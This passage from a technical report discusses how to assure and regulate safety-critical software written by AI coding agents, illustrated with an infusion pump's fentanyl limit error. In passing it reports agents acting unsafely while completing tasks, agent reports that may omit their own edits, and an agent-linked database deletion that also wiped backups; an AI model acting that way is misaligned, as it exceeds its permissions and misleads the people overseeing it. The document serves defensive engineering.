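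Newer benchmarks also have faults. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro after finding that SWE-bench Verified no longer gave a meaningful signal. The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that, in an audit of these tasks, investigating agents and a researcher judged 200 to be broken, while human engineers identified 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

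Many of these faults make agents look worse than they are, because the tests require details that were not in the task. But for 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers chose weak tests, which let an incomplete fix pass, as the most common problem. With that many weak tests, a perfect score could not support a claim about one change in 100,000.

A maintainer's approval is not a reliable measure of quality either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) summarises research on agents' pull requests in real projects. One study found that projects merged most of Claude Code's pull requests, but a person had first revised nearly half of those merged. Another found that most AI-generated pull requests received no human review. A third, covering 1,210 merged bug fixes, found that a merge is weak evidence of the code's quality afterwards.

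These studies count rejected or poor code, not hazards, so a pump maker would have to build its own trial. Clinicians and engineers could write tasks that contain realistic traps, such as a unit in a footnote or a drug missing from the list, and record the safe answer to each before any agent sees it. If the agent team made no hazardous errors on 3,000 sufficiently varied tasks, that would support a claim that its rate of such errors is below about 1 in 1,000 for work of that kind, as long as the team stayed the same.

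## Limits on what agents may change and release

Even one hazardous error in 1,000 changes is too many for a device that can kill a patient. Besides trying to prevent such errors, the manufacturer can design the pump and the release process so that a bad change does less harm.

### Partitioning and freedom from interference

Suppose the pump's processor runs two programs, the limit check and the screen display, and agents write only the display. A fault in the display could still defeat the check by overwriting the memory that holds the limits, using so much processor time that the check runs late, or sending the check a false message. In the car safety standard ISO 26262, a system has "freedom from interference" if a fault in one part cannot spread in these ways and break a safety requirement in another.

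Engineers usually keep the two programs separate by partitioning. The processor's memory protection blocks each program from writing to the other's memory, the operating system gives each one fixed time slots, and the check tests the sender, order and range of every message. If developers can show this separation, the display may stay at its lower level. Otherwise, the standards generally require every program on the processor to meet the strictest level that any of them needs.

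The software that enforces the partitions must itself meet the highest level, and agents should have no write access to its settings, because one wrong address could give the display program access to the limits. Engineers can test this by deliberately causing a fault in the display program, such as an endless loop, and confirming that the check still works on time.

Partitioning does not protect against wrong data that comes through the approved process. If an approved update puts an incorrect limit of 200 milligrams in the limits table, the partitions only keep the display from changing it.

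### A separate flow limiter

A second device that can override the pump gives stronger protection. The manufacturer could add a flow limiter with its own flow sensor, processor, power supply, valve and alarm. Engineers who do not work on the pump's main program would write the limiter's few hundred lines of code from the hazard analysis and the pharmacists' list. The agents would have no access to the limiter's code, its data or the port that loads its software. The code should be short enough for people to read in full, and perhaps to prove correct.

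A limiter with one fixed ceiling would miss the fentanyl error, though, because it measures volume while the drug limits are weights. If morphine comes at 1 milligram per millilitre and fentanyl at 50 micrograms per millilitre, the morphine limit is 10 millilitres an hour and the proper fentanyl limit is 4. The limiter has to allow 10, or it would block permitted doses of morphine. When the nurse enters 500 micrograms instead of 50.0, fentanyl flows at 10 millilitres an hour and the limiter does nothing. It would still halve the worst possible overdose, since the pump accepts fentanyl entries of up to about 20 millilitres an hour.

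To catch the error, the limiter must identify the drug in the syringe. It could have its own barcode reader and copy of the pharmacists' list, but this would add software and require an update whenever the list changes. Taking the drug's name from the pump's main program would be simpler, but then one fault could give both devices the wrong name. This would be a common-cause failure, in which a single cause disables two safeguards that the designers treated as independent.

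Even a few shared causes of failure can make it much more likely that both safeguards miss the same entry, as with two checkers whose misses are correlated. If the pump's check and the limiter each miss one excessive entry in 1,000, and one in 20 of those misses comes from a cause that disables both, about one excessive entry in 20,000 gets past both. If their failures were independent, the figure would be one in a million.

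### When protection can justify a lower integrity level

The main safety standards all give some credit for separate protection, on different terms.

| Standard | Possible credit | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C (aircraft) | The monitored function drops to the level that fits its loss | The monitor meets the original level, covers the relevant faults, and does not fail from the same cause |
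| ISO 26262 (cars) | An ASIL D requirement can become one part at D and one under ordinary quality management, or B and B, or C and A | The two parts are sufficiently independent |
| IEC 61508 (industry) | Two elements can together claim a systematic capability one step above their own | They are sufficiently independent, and the developer takes only one step |
| IEC 62304 (medical devices) | The software drops to a lower class | A control outside the software reduces the possible harm to that class |

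The split that suits agents best divides an ASIL D requirement into one part at ASIL D and one under ordinary quality management. People build the protective part to the full standard, and agents work on the rest. Splitting the requirement into two ASIL B parts would make half of the safety argument depend on agent-written code.

DO-178C's condition about loss of function is relevant to the pump because a limiter prevents overdoses but can't keep a drug flowing. Some patients depend on an infusion to maintain their blood pressure and could die within minutes if it stopped. Delivery software in a pump for such drugs would therefore stay in class C even with a perfect limiter. The case for a lower class is stronger if the pump delivers only drugs that a patient can safely go without until a nurse arrives.

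IEC 62304 classifies software on the assumption that it will fail, so restrictions on the agents cannot justify a lower safety class. They make a bad change less likely, but they don't protect the patient once a bad change is on the pump.

### Permissions for each agent

Under the principle of least privilege, each agent has only the access that its current task requires, and only for as long as it needs it. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends read-only access as the default. An agent that needs to change something then receives a separate permission for one action on one target, which expires afterwards. The pump team's permissions might look like this:

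| Agent | May change | May not change |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The plan | Pharmacists' list, code |
| Coder | Its own copy of the pump program | Limiter, acceptance tests, build settings |
| Tester | Its own tests | Pump program, acceptance tests |
| Reviewer | Review comments | Everything else |
| Releaser | The version on one named ward, using one approved build | Code, signing key, archive of old versions |

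The coder and the releaser need separate credentials, so that no agent can both write a change and install it. The manufacturer must also trace indirect access, such as access through a service that acts on an agent's behalf or issues new credentials. An instruction in the prompt not to touch something doesn't remove the agent's access to it.

Jarmak advises testing both that permitted actions succeed and that forbidden ones are refused. When the releaser tries to install a build under its ordinary identity, it should be refused. Under its temporary identity, it should be able to install the build on the named ward but not on the ward next door. The manufacturer should repeat these tests whenever a role or tool changes.

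Tight permissions have drawbacks. Jarmak cites one organisation's account of a year of using agents, in which agents with too little access reasoned from incomplete information. A planner that could not read the pharmacists' notes would have this problem. Giving agents broad read access and narrow write access avoids it, but an agent can disclose whatever it reads, so it should not have access to patient records. Approval requests also take up people's attention, and people who receive many nearly identical requests start to approve them by reflex. It is better to ask a person to approve one complete installation plan than each command within it.

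### How strong the evidence for these practices is

Jarmak grades the evidence for each practice. "Strong" evidence is a controlled comparison or a similarly specific measurement. "Directional" evidence supports the mechanism but not the whole recommendation, and "corroborating" evidence consists of case reports.

| Practice | Evidence that Jarmak found |
|---|---|
| Read-only default, expiring write access, backups out of agents' reach | Two practitioners' accounts, both corroborating |
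| Checking the actual files instead of the agent's report | One directional study and one practitioner's account |
| Several layers of defence against hidden instructions | Three directional sources, none of which measured the full set of defences |
| Extending an agent's authority one type of action at a time | One directional article, and one strong study of how well users understood agents |
| Labelling machine-written code | One strong laboratory study of 28 developers |
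| Testing that an approval step can really stop a change | Two directional sources |

Jarmak assigned these grades without independent graders. In a ranking of 52 practices by the consequences of getting them wrong, higher-ranked practices were no more likely to have strong evidence than lower-ranked ones (the correlation was −0.004).

Limited evidence is less of a problem for permissions than for most of these practices. Engineers know without running a trial that an agent can't sign a build if it lacks the signing key, and they can test whether it has the key. There is still little evidence of how much harm such limits prevent in practice.

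Jarmak reports that in 66% of 6,560 benchmark trials run by Zhou and colleagues (2026), agents completed the task but also did something unsafe. The tasks had risks deliberately planted in them, so the figure does not estimate how often agents act unsafely at work. It does show that completing a task is poor evidence that an agent stayed within its limits.

The same caution applies when a manufacturer gives an agent more authority. Jarmak cites a proposal to do this once people approve about 95% of the agent's requests unchanged, but found no measurement supporting that figure. Hundreds of successful restarts of a test server would be little evidence that the agent should be allowed to install software on pumps.

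### From approved code to a signed build

Once people have approved a change, a build service that agents cannot alter should turn it into the version that goes on the pumps:

1. The service fetches the exact version of the code that people approved.
2. It takes the acceptance tests, compiler settings and approved proof exclusions from a protected store.
3. It builds the program on two separate machines and compares the results.
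4. It runs the tests on that build and records every attempt.
5. It signs the build, together with a record of how it was made.
6. The pumps accept only builds with a valid signature.

Build settings need as much protection as code, because a release build can leave out code that the debug build runs, as one did in the Bun rewrite.

A test result applies only to the version that the service tested, even if the next edit is small. Jarmak also recommends recording a result as "indeterminate" if the tests may not have run properly. Jarmak cites a study of 1,960 Java projects in which developers reran 3.2% of builds, and about 68% of those were flaky, meaning the result could change when the code had not. If the service kept rerunning a failed test until it passed and recorded only the pass, some bad builds would get through by chance.

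Repeatable builds produce a bit-for-bit identical file from the same inputs. If two machines run the same build and their files differ, someone may have tampered with one of the machines. Comparing the files would not reveal a fault that both machines share or a wrong limit in the source code.

The manufacturer should also confirm that each step can block a release. Jarmak describes a check in one of their own systems that stopped enforcing its rule when a program it needed was missing. On a test pump, engineers could switch off each part of the release process in turn and verify that an unapproved build still cannot be installed.

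### Provenance and the SLSA levels

The signed record in step 5 is the build's provenance, a verifiable account of who or what produced it, from which inputs and by which steps. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification, sets levels for such records. Version 1.2, released in November 2025, added a second scale, for source code (SLSA, 2025).

| Level | Build | Source |
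|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of the builder, the process and the main inputs | Version control |
| 2 | A hosted service creates and signs the record | Permanent history, with a record of how each version arose |
| 3 | Builds cannot affect one another, and build steps cannot reach the signing key | The system continuously enforces the organisation's own rules |
| 4 | No such level yet | Two trusted people agree to every change |

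SLSA defines a trusted person as a human. At Source level 4, one other person must therefore review a change that an engineer submits, and two people must review a change that an agent submits. Reviews by agents do not count toward this requirement, however many agents there are and whichever vendors they come from.

SLSA lets an organisation exempt a "trusted robot" from a rule, such as Dependabot, which updates a project's third-party components. A robot qualifies only if no single person can influence its identity or code. A language model agent fits this description poorly because a single document it reads can change what it does.

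SLSA's definition of source also limits what the record contains. SLSA traces software back only to work that people directly wrote or reviewed, so the record omits the model and prompt that came before it. If nobody has reviewed an agent's code, the code arguably isn't source in this sense, and a useful record would have to go back to the original request.

SLSA does not cover code quality. A pump build with an unsafe fentanyl limit of 200 milligrams could still have valid provenance at build level 3. A hospital could use that provenance to confirm that nobody had altered the build after testing.

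### The NIST framework and IEC 62443-4-1

The Secure Software Development Framework (SP 800-218), from the US standards agency NIST, lists outcomes and leaves the methods to the software maker. The current draft, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), calls for separate, protected environments for development, building, testing and distribution, and for least-privilege access to code and settings. Its examples include repeatable builds, signed code and having a designated code owner approve every change that others make.

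The draft also adds a practice on updates. According to NIST's slides, makers should test updates and deliver them responsibly, "preferably allowing customers to control any updates". A hospital could then update its pumps at a quiet hour, but if it put off an urgent correction, the pumps would stay in use with the fault.

Version 1.1 of NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework*, from February 2022, is the latest version NIST is known to have made final. NIST planned to finish version 1.2 by 31 March 2026, but in April the framework's web page still listed the December draft as its latest news. A companion document, SP 800-218A, final since July 2024, adds practices for developing AI models, so it mainly concerns the model's vendor rather than a pump maker that uses the model.

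IEC 62443-4-1 covers secure development of industrial control products, such as the controllers in a chemical plant. Its requirements include protecting the development environment, controlling private signing keys, letting customers check that files are intact, using testers independent of the developers, and delivering security updates safely. IEC 81001-5-1 adapts much of this to health software, so it fits the pump better.

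These frameworks mostly describe people and build machines. A manufacturer that used agents would have to extend its records under each one.

| Framework | Existing subject of the records | What to add about agents |
|---|---|---|
| SLSA, build | Builder, process and inputs | A link to the agent run that produced the code |
| SLSA, source | Who changed and approved each version | A separate identity for each agent, the model version, and the people who approved |
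| SP 800-218 | Access, security checks and archived releases | Each agent's permissions, with its prompts and instruction files archived beside the release |
| SP 800-218A | The vendor's development of the model | The vendor's evidence for the exact model version in use |
| IEC 62443-4-1 | Development environment, keys and testing | Which models wrote and tested the code, and which systems each could reach |

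Early formats for such records exist. *Predicate Specification* (2026), a draft with no clear official standing, records whether a person or an AI wrote a change, which model and instructions the AI used, and whether a human approved the result. TODO Group (2026) describes a demonstration of OpenFab, which signs a record of each agent-written build, keeps the agent's instructions under version control and requires a set number of human approvals. But OpenFab also generates the acceptance criteria from the request. If it misread the fentanyl unit when doing so, the wrong limit could pass its checks, and OpenFab could sign an accurate record of that pass.

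The Linux kernel project uses a simpler label, a line in each change that names the agent and the model version. Such labels can be wrong. Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance* describes a tool that added an AI credit, after the developer's last review, to changes made with AI switched off. Labels can also disappear when developers combine or copy changes. For the pump, the system that runs the agents should therefore write the record, and neither the agents nor the editing tools should be able to alter it.

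### Staged release and monitoring

In a staged release, a new version runs on a few pumps under observation before it is extended to more. For a medical device, a regulator may have to approve the change first. Staging limits the number of patients at risk, but a small first stage can easily miss a fault. Suppose nurses make one excessive entry per pump per month, and 2% of those entries involve fentanyl. A month-long trial on 50 pumps would produce about 50 excessive entries, with a 36% chance that none was for fentanyl.

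Even if one was, the pump would start normally and report no error. Monitoring has to compare the actual rates with an independent reference, in this case the pharmacists' list, and warn a nurse as soon as an infusion exceeds its limit.

The manufacturer could look for the fault before any patient depends on the new version by running it in "shadow mode", where the old version controls the pump while the new one receives the same entries and only records what it would have done. Comparing the two versions would not expose the fentanyl error, because the old limit of 10 milligrams an hour was also too high to stop any fentanyl entry, so both would accept the same overdose. Here too, the manufacturer has to compare the new version with the list.

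The manufacturer should decide in advance what will halt the rollout. One confirmed infusion above its listed limit would be a reasonable trigger. The manufacturer could let agents halt a rollout but not resume it. Halting would stop further installations without switching off any pump that is treating a patient.

### What rollback can and cannot undo

Rollback, which reinstalls an earlier version, cannot reverse doses already given. It also would not remove the danger from the fentanyl error, because the old version lacks a useful fentanyl limit too. The hospital would have to install a corrected version or stop giving fentanyl through these pumps until it had one.

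Stored data can make rollback dangerous. Suppose a corrected version saves the fentanyl limit as 200 micrograms, and the manufacturer then goes back to a version that reads every limit in milligrams. The old version would read the limit as 200 milligrams and recreate the original fault. Engineers should rehearse each rollback with data saved by the new version, and the pumps should change version only between infusions. Rollback may also reopen security holes that the new version closed.

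Lost data can be recovered only if a separate copy survives. Jarmak describes a database deletion in spring 2026, apparently the PocketOS case, in which the backups were also lost because the same credentials gave access to both. No credential available to an agent should allow it to delete or overwrite backups, or to shorten how long the manufacturer keeps them.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

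The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes some of these practices legal duties. The Act covers hardware and software that connect, directly or indirectly, to another device or network, as McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act* explains. It exempts products that fall under the EU's medical device rules, so it doesn't apply to the pump itself. It would normally cover an industrial controller, and it might cover hospital software that isn't a medical device.

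Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. Once a manufacturer becomes aware of one, it has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to follow up with a full notification (DLA Piper, 2026). A severe incident could include an attacker planting malicious code in the manufacturer's update channel, which an agent would use to release software. Manufacturers should ensure that an agent's warning of an attack reaches a person quickly, since a regulator might argue that the company became aware when its agent detected the attack.

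The remaining duties, including the cybersecurity conformity assessment of new products, apply from 11 December 2027 (Skadden, *Get Ready*, 2026). According to Addleshaw Goddard, products already on the market by then come under those duties only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them afterwards. The reporting duties cover older products even if they are unmodified and no longer supported. A company whose agents update an old controller every week would therefore need to check whether any single change, or all the changes together, amount to a substantial modification that brings the controller under the full rules.

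## Approval of software changes in medicine, transport and finance

Regulators of critical products mostly approve a defined version. When the maker changes the software, it has to work out whether that approval still holds. Agent teams strain this arrangement by changing software so often. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, aims to decide on the usual application for a device like the pump within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer's answers. At the rate of Copilot Cowork's busy day in October, agents would merge about 109,000 changes in 90 days.

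Approval applies to what the manufacturer releases, not to what agents draft or merge, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. Agents could produce thousands of drafts while the pumps keep running the approved version, and the manufacturer could submit the result as one new version. However, a large batch of changes is harder to assess than a small one, and waiting for it delays urgent corrections. The manufacturer therefore needs to know which changes it can release without new approval.

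### Change impact analysis and regression testing

In a change impact analysis, engineers determine what a change could affect and which reviews, tests and proofs they must repeat. They start from the exact difference between the approved version and the new one, including data, build settings and third-party parts. They then follow the trace links and the flow of data to everything that depends on an altered part.

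Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained* describes how ARP4754B, an aviation guideline for developing whole systems, sorts every element into one of four categories and ties assurance work to each category. The same categories would fit the pump.

| Category | Example on the pump | Work that follows |
|---|---|---|
| New | The table with a limit for each drug | Full development and verification |
| Modified | The comparison between rate and limit | New reviews, tests and proof |
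| Affected | The alarm message, whose code is the same but which now displays different limits | Retesting with the new limits |
| Unmodified and unaffected | Battery charging | None, but engineers record why |

Parts of the software that a change affects but nobody edited are the easiest to overlook. For example, if an old alarm message prints "milligrams" after every limit, it will mislead nurses about fentanyl, whose limits are in micrograms.

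Regression testing means rerunning earlier tests to find anything that has stopped working. Agents can run the whole automated suite after every change, so choosing which tests to rerun matters mainly for slow ones, such as trials on real pumps. Passing these tests shows only that the old behaviour still works, so the new limits need their own tests.

An agent can write a fluent impact analysis that leaves out one of its own edits, so the list of altered files should come from the version control system. When releases are frequent, ten updates that each have a negligible effect may together have a serious one, so engineers should compare each release with both the previous release and the last version the regulator approved.

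### Changes and third-party software under IEC 62304

The medical software standard covers development and maintenance, but not validation or final release of the device (IEC, 2006). The 2015 text still applies. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, reports that the July 2026 working draft of the next edition puts its guidance on AI in an annex that adds no mandatory requirements.

Under the current text, developers may change a controlled item only in response to an approved change request. The manufacturer must analyse whether the change adds a new cause of a hazardous situation or interferes with an existing safeguard. It must then repeat any verification that the change has invalidated, and keep records linking the request, the approval and any problem report. IntuitionLabs notes that labelling the work "maintenance" does not by itself justify less verification. An agent could draft the change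 request, but requiring approval would add little protection if the same agent could grant it.

The standard has a category for third-party software called "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP). It includes generally available software not made for the device, and older software without adequate development records. For a class C pump, the manufacturer must specify what it needs from each SOUP item, record the exact version and review the supplier's published list of faults. The manufacturer's maintenance plan must also cover SOUP upgrades and patches.

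A coding agent that adds a library of drug names creates a new item of software of unknown provenance (SOUP) for people to assess. The manufacturer could let agents use only libraries from an approved list. Code that agents wrote for an earlier product might also count as SOUP if nobody kept proper records of its development. The model that wrote the code would not count as SOUP, because it is not part of the medical device.

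### What the FDA expects of development tools

FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on software that manufacturers use for production and for their quality management systems, the procedures and records through which they control their work. The FDA issued it on 3 February, a day after new US quality rules took effect, to replace a version from September 2025. It gives no recommendations on verifying the software inside a device, and it has no equivalent of aviation's tool qualification levels.

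Under the guidance, ordinary development tools need little checking. In one example, a programmer uses a debugger while writing a program for the quality system and removes all the debugger's content before the program goes into use. The FDA does not count the debugger as part of the quality system and recommends only a light check that it works. This example is a poor precedent for coding agents, because their output stays in the product.

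The FDA expects more of software that makes decisions. It considers a function to carry high process risk if its failure could foreseeably lead to a quality problem that compromises safety. Its guidance gives two examples of a system that orders and delivers manufacturing materials. The risk is intermediate if a qualified person checks the materials before use, but high if the system does the checking too.

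By analogy, an agent that accepts pump builds without human review would be high risk. The FDA lists automated change control among functions that are generally not high risk, but that description fits an agent that routes change requests better than one that approves or rejects them. For either agent, the manufacturer should record its intended use, the risk analysis, the tests, any faults found, the conclusion, and who did the testing and when. System logs can serve as evidence. The guidance is not binding, but manufacturers are legally required to validate such software.

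### Predetermined change control plans

A manufacturer can sometimes obtain approval for changes before making them. Its application includes a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make and how it will test them. If the regulator authorises the plan, changes that follow it need no further application.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) divides a plan into three parts. A plan for later updates to the pump's limits might read as follows.

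| Part of the plan | Possible content for the pump |
|---|---|
| Description of changes | Add a drug or alter a limit, within a range that clinicians have approved for that drug. No change to the program code |
| Change plan | A qualified checker compares every value and unit with the pharmacists' signed list and must find no mismatch. Simulated pumps test each new limit. Pumps install the table only between infusions, and the manufacturer notifies the wards |
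| Impact assessment | The risks of each change and of all changes together, such as nurses confusing similar names as the list grows |

The changes must be specific and stay within the device's original intended use. A plan to install "any improvement the agents propose" would not meet these requirements, because nobody could assess its effects in advance. The IMDRF also expects quantitative, clinically meaningful acceptance criteria and a mechanism that stops any change that does not meet them.

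In the United States, the best-developed guidance covers only products that contain AI. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) applies to AI-enabled devices on all three main routes to market: 510(k), for devices similar to one already sold; De Novo, for new types of device with low or moderate risk; and premarket approval, for the highest-risk devices. It would not cover the pump, which contains no AI.

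The underlying law, section 515C of the federal device statute, is broader. Congress added it in December 2022, and it covers predetermined change control plans for devices that would otherwise need a new 510(k) or a supplement to a premarket approval, according to Innolitics' *2024 Draft FDA Guidance* (2024). Citeline's *FDA Drops Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* reports that the FDA's draft guidance on these plans includes sterilisation, packaging and certain software updates among its examples. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists finalising that draft among the FDA's top priorities. The law already allows such a plan, but a pump maker should ask the agency about the draft's status before relying on it.

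A plan could probably cover changes written by agents, because the IMDRF's principles concern what will change and how the manufacturer will check it, and set no condition on who writes the change. The manufacturer should still be careful about how it describes the agents. If the plan relies on a particular model, replacing that model would mean revising the plan, and the IMDRF expects most revisions to need new authorisation. A plan that relies instead on the signed list and the qualified checker would not need revising when the model changes.

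Plans also make the first application longer and harder to review, and some countries do not accept them. The IMDRF warns that some regulators may not allow different changes at different hospitals, which would matter here because each hospital's pharmacists may want their own limits.

### The pump change on the medical route

The move from one limit to a limit per drug is not covered by any existing plan, so it would go through the full process in the United States:

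1. A person with authority over the product approves a change request, based on the pharmacists' list with its units.
2. Engineers analyse the new risks. A table with two units introduces a new cause of overdose, so they add a requirement that every row state its unit.
3. The agent team writes the change, and people and qualified tools verify it as class C software.
4. Engineers repeat the invalidated tests and validate the new limits and alarm with ward staff.
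5. The manufacturer submits a new 510(k) and waits for clearance before releasing the update.

The last step is necessary because US rules require a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under FDA guidance from 2017, altering a safeguard against serious harm normally meets that test. The limit check is such a safeguard, so this edit would normally need a new 510(k) even though it is small.

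The manufacturer could include the PCCP for later limits in the same application. The IMDRF suggests submitting a plan with a product's first change, rather than with its original application, to avoid delaying the launch. After clearance, agents could prepare a new table every week without another 510(k), but a change to the alarm would still need its own assessment.

The FDA's review might not catch the fentanyl error. Reviewers assess the manufacturer's documents and do not normally retest the software. If the requirement, code and test report all gave 200 milligrams, the documents would look consistent, and someone would have to notice that the number was clinically absurd.

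If the error reached the wards, the process for correcting it would depend on whether it began in the code or in the cleared specification. If the specification gave 200 micrograms and only the code was wrong, a change made solely to restore the specification would normally need no new 510(k). The manufacturer would still have to report the correction to the FDA within 10 working days of starting it if it was made to reduce a health risk. If the specification itself gave 200 milligrams, correcting it would alter a safeguard and might need a new application. The manufacturer would then have to ask the FDA how to protect patients in the meantime.

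### Cars: UN Regulation 156

In countries that use UN vehicle rules, a national authority approves each type of vehicle before the manufacturer sells it. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), in force since 22 January 2021, extends this approval to later software updates. The authority assesses the manufacturer's software update management system as well as the vehicle, and certifies the system for up to three years.

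The carmaker must record and store specific information about every update, as Zastrow (2021) of the carmaker Stellantis explains. The main items are:

- the update's purpose and the systems it affects
- the vehicles it is for, and confirmation that it suits their current configuration
- whether it affects a type-approved system or that system's compliance, and whether the maker sought approval
- the configuration before and after
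- how and under what conditions the vehicle installs it
- confirmation that it passed verification and validation.

Approved vehicle systems may carry a regulatory software identification number, the RXSWIN. According to UL Solutions, the number begins "RX79" for steering, which comes under UN Regulation 79. An inspector can read the number from the car to check whether the installed software matches the approval. If an update fails, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous software version or enter a safe state.

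An update that affects a vehicle's approved characteristics needs an extension of the approval before release. The carmaker can release other updates under its certified system without applying for each one. Agents could then update a music player every day, but safety would depend on the carmaker classifying each update correctly. If an agent wrongly entered "no approved system affected" for a steering change, the authority might never learn of the change. A person should confirm that entry, or a tool should derive it from the files that changed.

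The regulation is changing. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) reports that a new series of amendments may require carmakers to change their management systems, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 156* lists further proposals from April and May 2026. A carmaker must check which series applies to its approval. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards instead of seeking type approval.

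### Aircraft: reassessing a changed program

When a developer modifies approved airborne software, the FAA's circular AC 20-115D calls for a change impact analysis to establish the extent of the changes, their effects and the verification needed. The developer carries out that verification and summarises the analysis in the certification plan or the final accomplishment summary. Evidence about unaffected parts remains valid if the analysis supports it. The aerospace industry group AIA (2022) adds that developers must also consider how a change affects cybersecurity.

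The original approval can also support reusing unmodified software in another aircraft, but only if the software's level is high enough for the new use. The developer must first examine the software's service history and plan how to resolve any safety problems.

Evidence about the development process is harder to carry over to an agent team. The FAA lets companies keep using processes built on the older DO-178B for new software only if they have made no significant changes to those processes or to the development environment. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* sets the same condition in Europe. Replacing programmers with agents would probably count as a significant change, so the company would have to move to DO-178C. The FAA is less strict about modifications to old software, for which it accepts process improvements that the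 company has written into revised plans.

Who approves the change depends on its effect on airworthiness. The authority approves major changes, while in Europe a company with a design organisation approval can approve minor ones itself. Under EASA's guidance, a change to level A or B code is generally major unless the developer only varies a parameter within a range it has already verified. A similar principle would favour a pump whose limits can be changed without changing the code.

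Aviation rules also allow "user-modifiable" software, which an airline can change within approved limits without further review by the authority. The rest of the program must be protected from those changes. For software that engineers load into an installed unit, the FAA calls for a way to verify the part number of the loaded software and for safeguards against starting the loader in flight.

### Finance: the Digital Operational Resilience Act

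Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, banks and insurers approve their own software changes, following procedures that supervisors can inspect. A regulator does not have to approve each change. A failed update can still disable an essential service such as card payments.

The detailed rules are in Article 17 of a 2024 Commission regulation, which Springlex's *Article 17 ICT change management* (2024) reproduces. They cover all changes to software, hardware, firmware, systems and security settings. The firm must plan, test and document each change, verify that it meets the firm's security requirements, and prepare a way to abort or reverse it. Emergency changes can go ahead faster, but the firm must assess and approve them afterwards. Smaller firms in a simplified regime must still have a documented procedure for all changes (Advisera,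 *Article 38*). Regulation Tomorrow notes that a May 2025 correction to the regulation concerned incident management, so it did not change these duties.

DORA also requires testing whether or not a system has changed. Most firms must test all systems that support critical or important functions at least once a year, and the testers must be independent. Usually every three years, firms selected by supervisors must also undergo threat-led penetration tests, in which specialists imitate real attackers.

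The hardest requirement for an agent team to meet is that those who approve changes must be independent of those who request and implement them. The article refers to "functions", meaning parts of the organisation, and does not settle whether an agent may approve changes. A bank could put an approving agent under a separate department, but the agent might miss the same faults as the coding agent if both ran on the same model. People could not carefully approve more than 1,000 changes a day, so a bank could group changes into releases for people to approve.

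### How the sectors compare

Under all of these regimes, the need for approval does not depend on whether a person or an agent wrote the change. The regimes differ more in how much the maker can decide for itself.

| Sector | Who approves | Main evidence | Advance approval of a class of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, US | The FDA if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, otherwise the manufacturer | Risk analysis, repeated verification, and a record of why any change did not need an application | Yes, through a PCCP |
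| Cars, UN rules | The national authority if the update affects the type approval, otherwise the carmaker | A record of each update, its compatibility and its tests | Partly. The authority certifies the management system, and the carmaker can then release updates that do not affect the type approval |
| Aircraft | The authority for major changes. In Europe, an approved design organisation can approve minor ones | Change impact analysis and the verification it calls for | Yes, for user-modifiable software within approved limits |
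| Finance, EU | A function within the firm that is independent of those requesting and making the change | Security checks, test results, and a plan for reversing the change | Regulators do not approve individual changes. A firm can define routine classes, but its duties still cover every change |

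## Human review and legal responsibility

Each of these approval regimes depends on a person or an organisation accepting a change. The approval record usually shows who accepted which version and when, but it doesn't show whether that person read or understood the code. An engineer could sign off the pump change after spending two hours checking it against the pharmacists' list, or after glancing at it for ten seconds.

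With agents, people sometimes approve work before there is any code to read. *TinyMonOS* (2026) describes an operating system that an agent built after a human set goals, answered a few of its questions and said "go". The agent finished the system 35 minutes after the human approved the plan. It ran its own scripted checks 125 times, with 23 failures, and some of the checks also had defects. The human's approval was therefore evidence about the plan, not the code.

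### Review capacity

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites a developer whose weekly output rose from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000 after they adopted coding agents. The table shows how long it would take to read that much code at three assumed speeds, with 200 lines an hour as the middle case.

| Lines read per hour | 300-line pump change | 10,000 lines | 20,000 lines |
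|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 hours | 100 hours | 200 hours |
| 200 | 1.5 hours | 50 hours | 100 hours |
| 400 | 45 minutes | 25 hours | 50 hours |

Few people could read code carefully for 40 hours a week. If a reviewer can manage 20 hours at the middle speed, one developer producing 20,000 lines a week needs five reviewers, or ten if two people must read every change. A single reviewer covering all 20,000 lines in 20 hours would have 3.6 seconds per line. At Copilot Cowork's pace on its busy October day, an engineer reading at the middle speed would read about 12 lines between merges.

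The pump change is small enough to read, but review becomes difficult when agents produce large changes every week. The manufacturer could then cap the agents' submissions at what its reviewers can read. If two reviewers each read every line for 20 hours a week, the cap would be 4,000 lines a week. The agents would produce less code than they could, but without a cap, unread changes pile up, as another developer cited by Ferris and Bonilla found, and the growing queue puts pressure on reviewers to skim.

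### How well people understand code from agents

Even reviewers with enough time may not understand what they accept. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 54 computer science students to one of two AI helpers and gave each student 50 minutes to build a web game, a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. One group had an agent that edited their files directly. The other had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

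The students then answered up to 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets included in the questions. Finally, they had 20 minutes to add features without the agent.

| Question | Agent group, correct | Chatbot group, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
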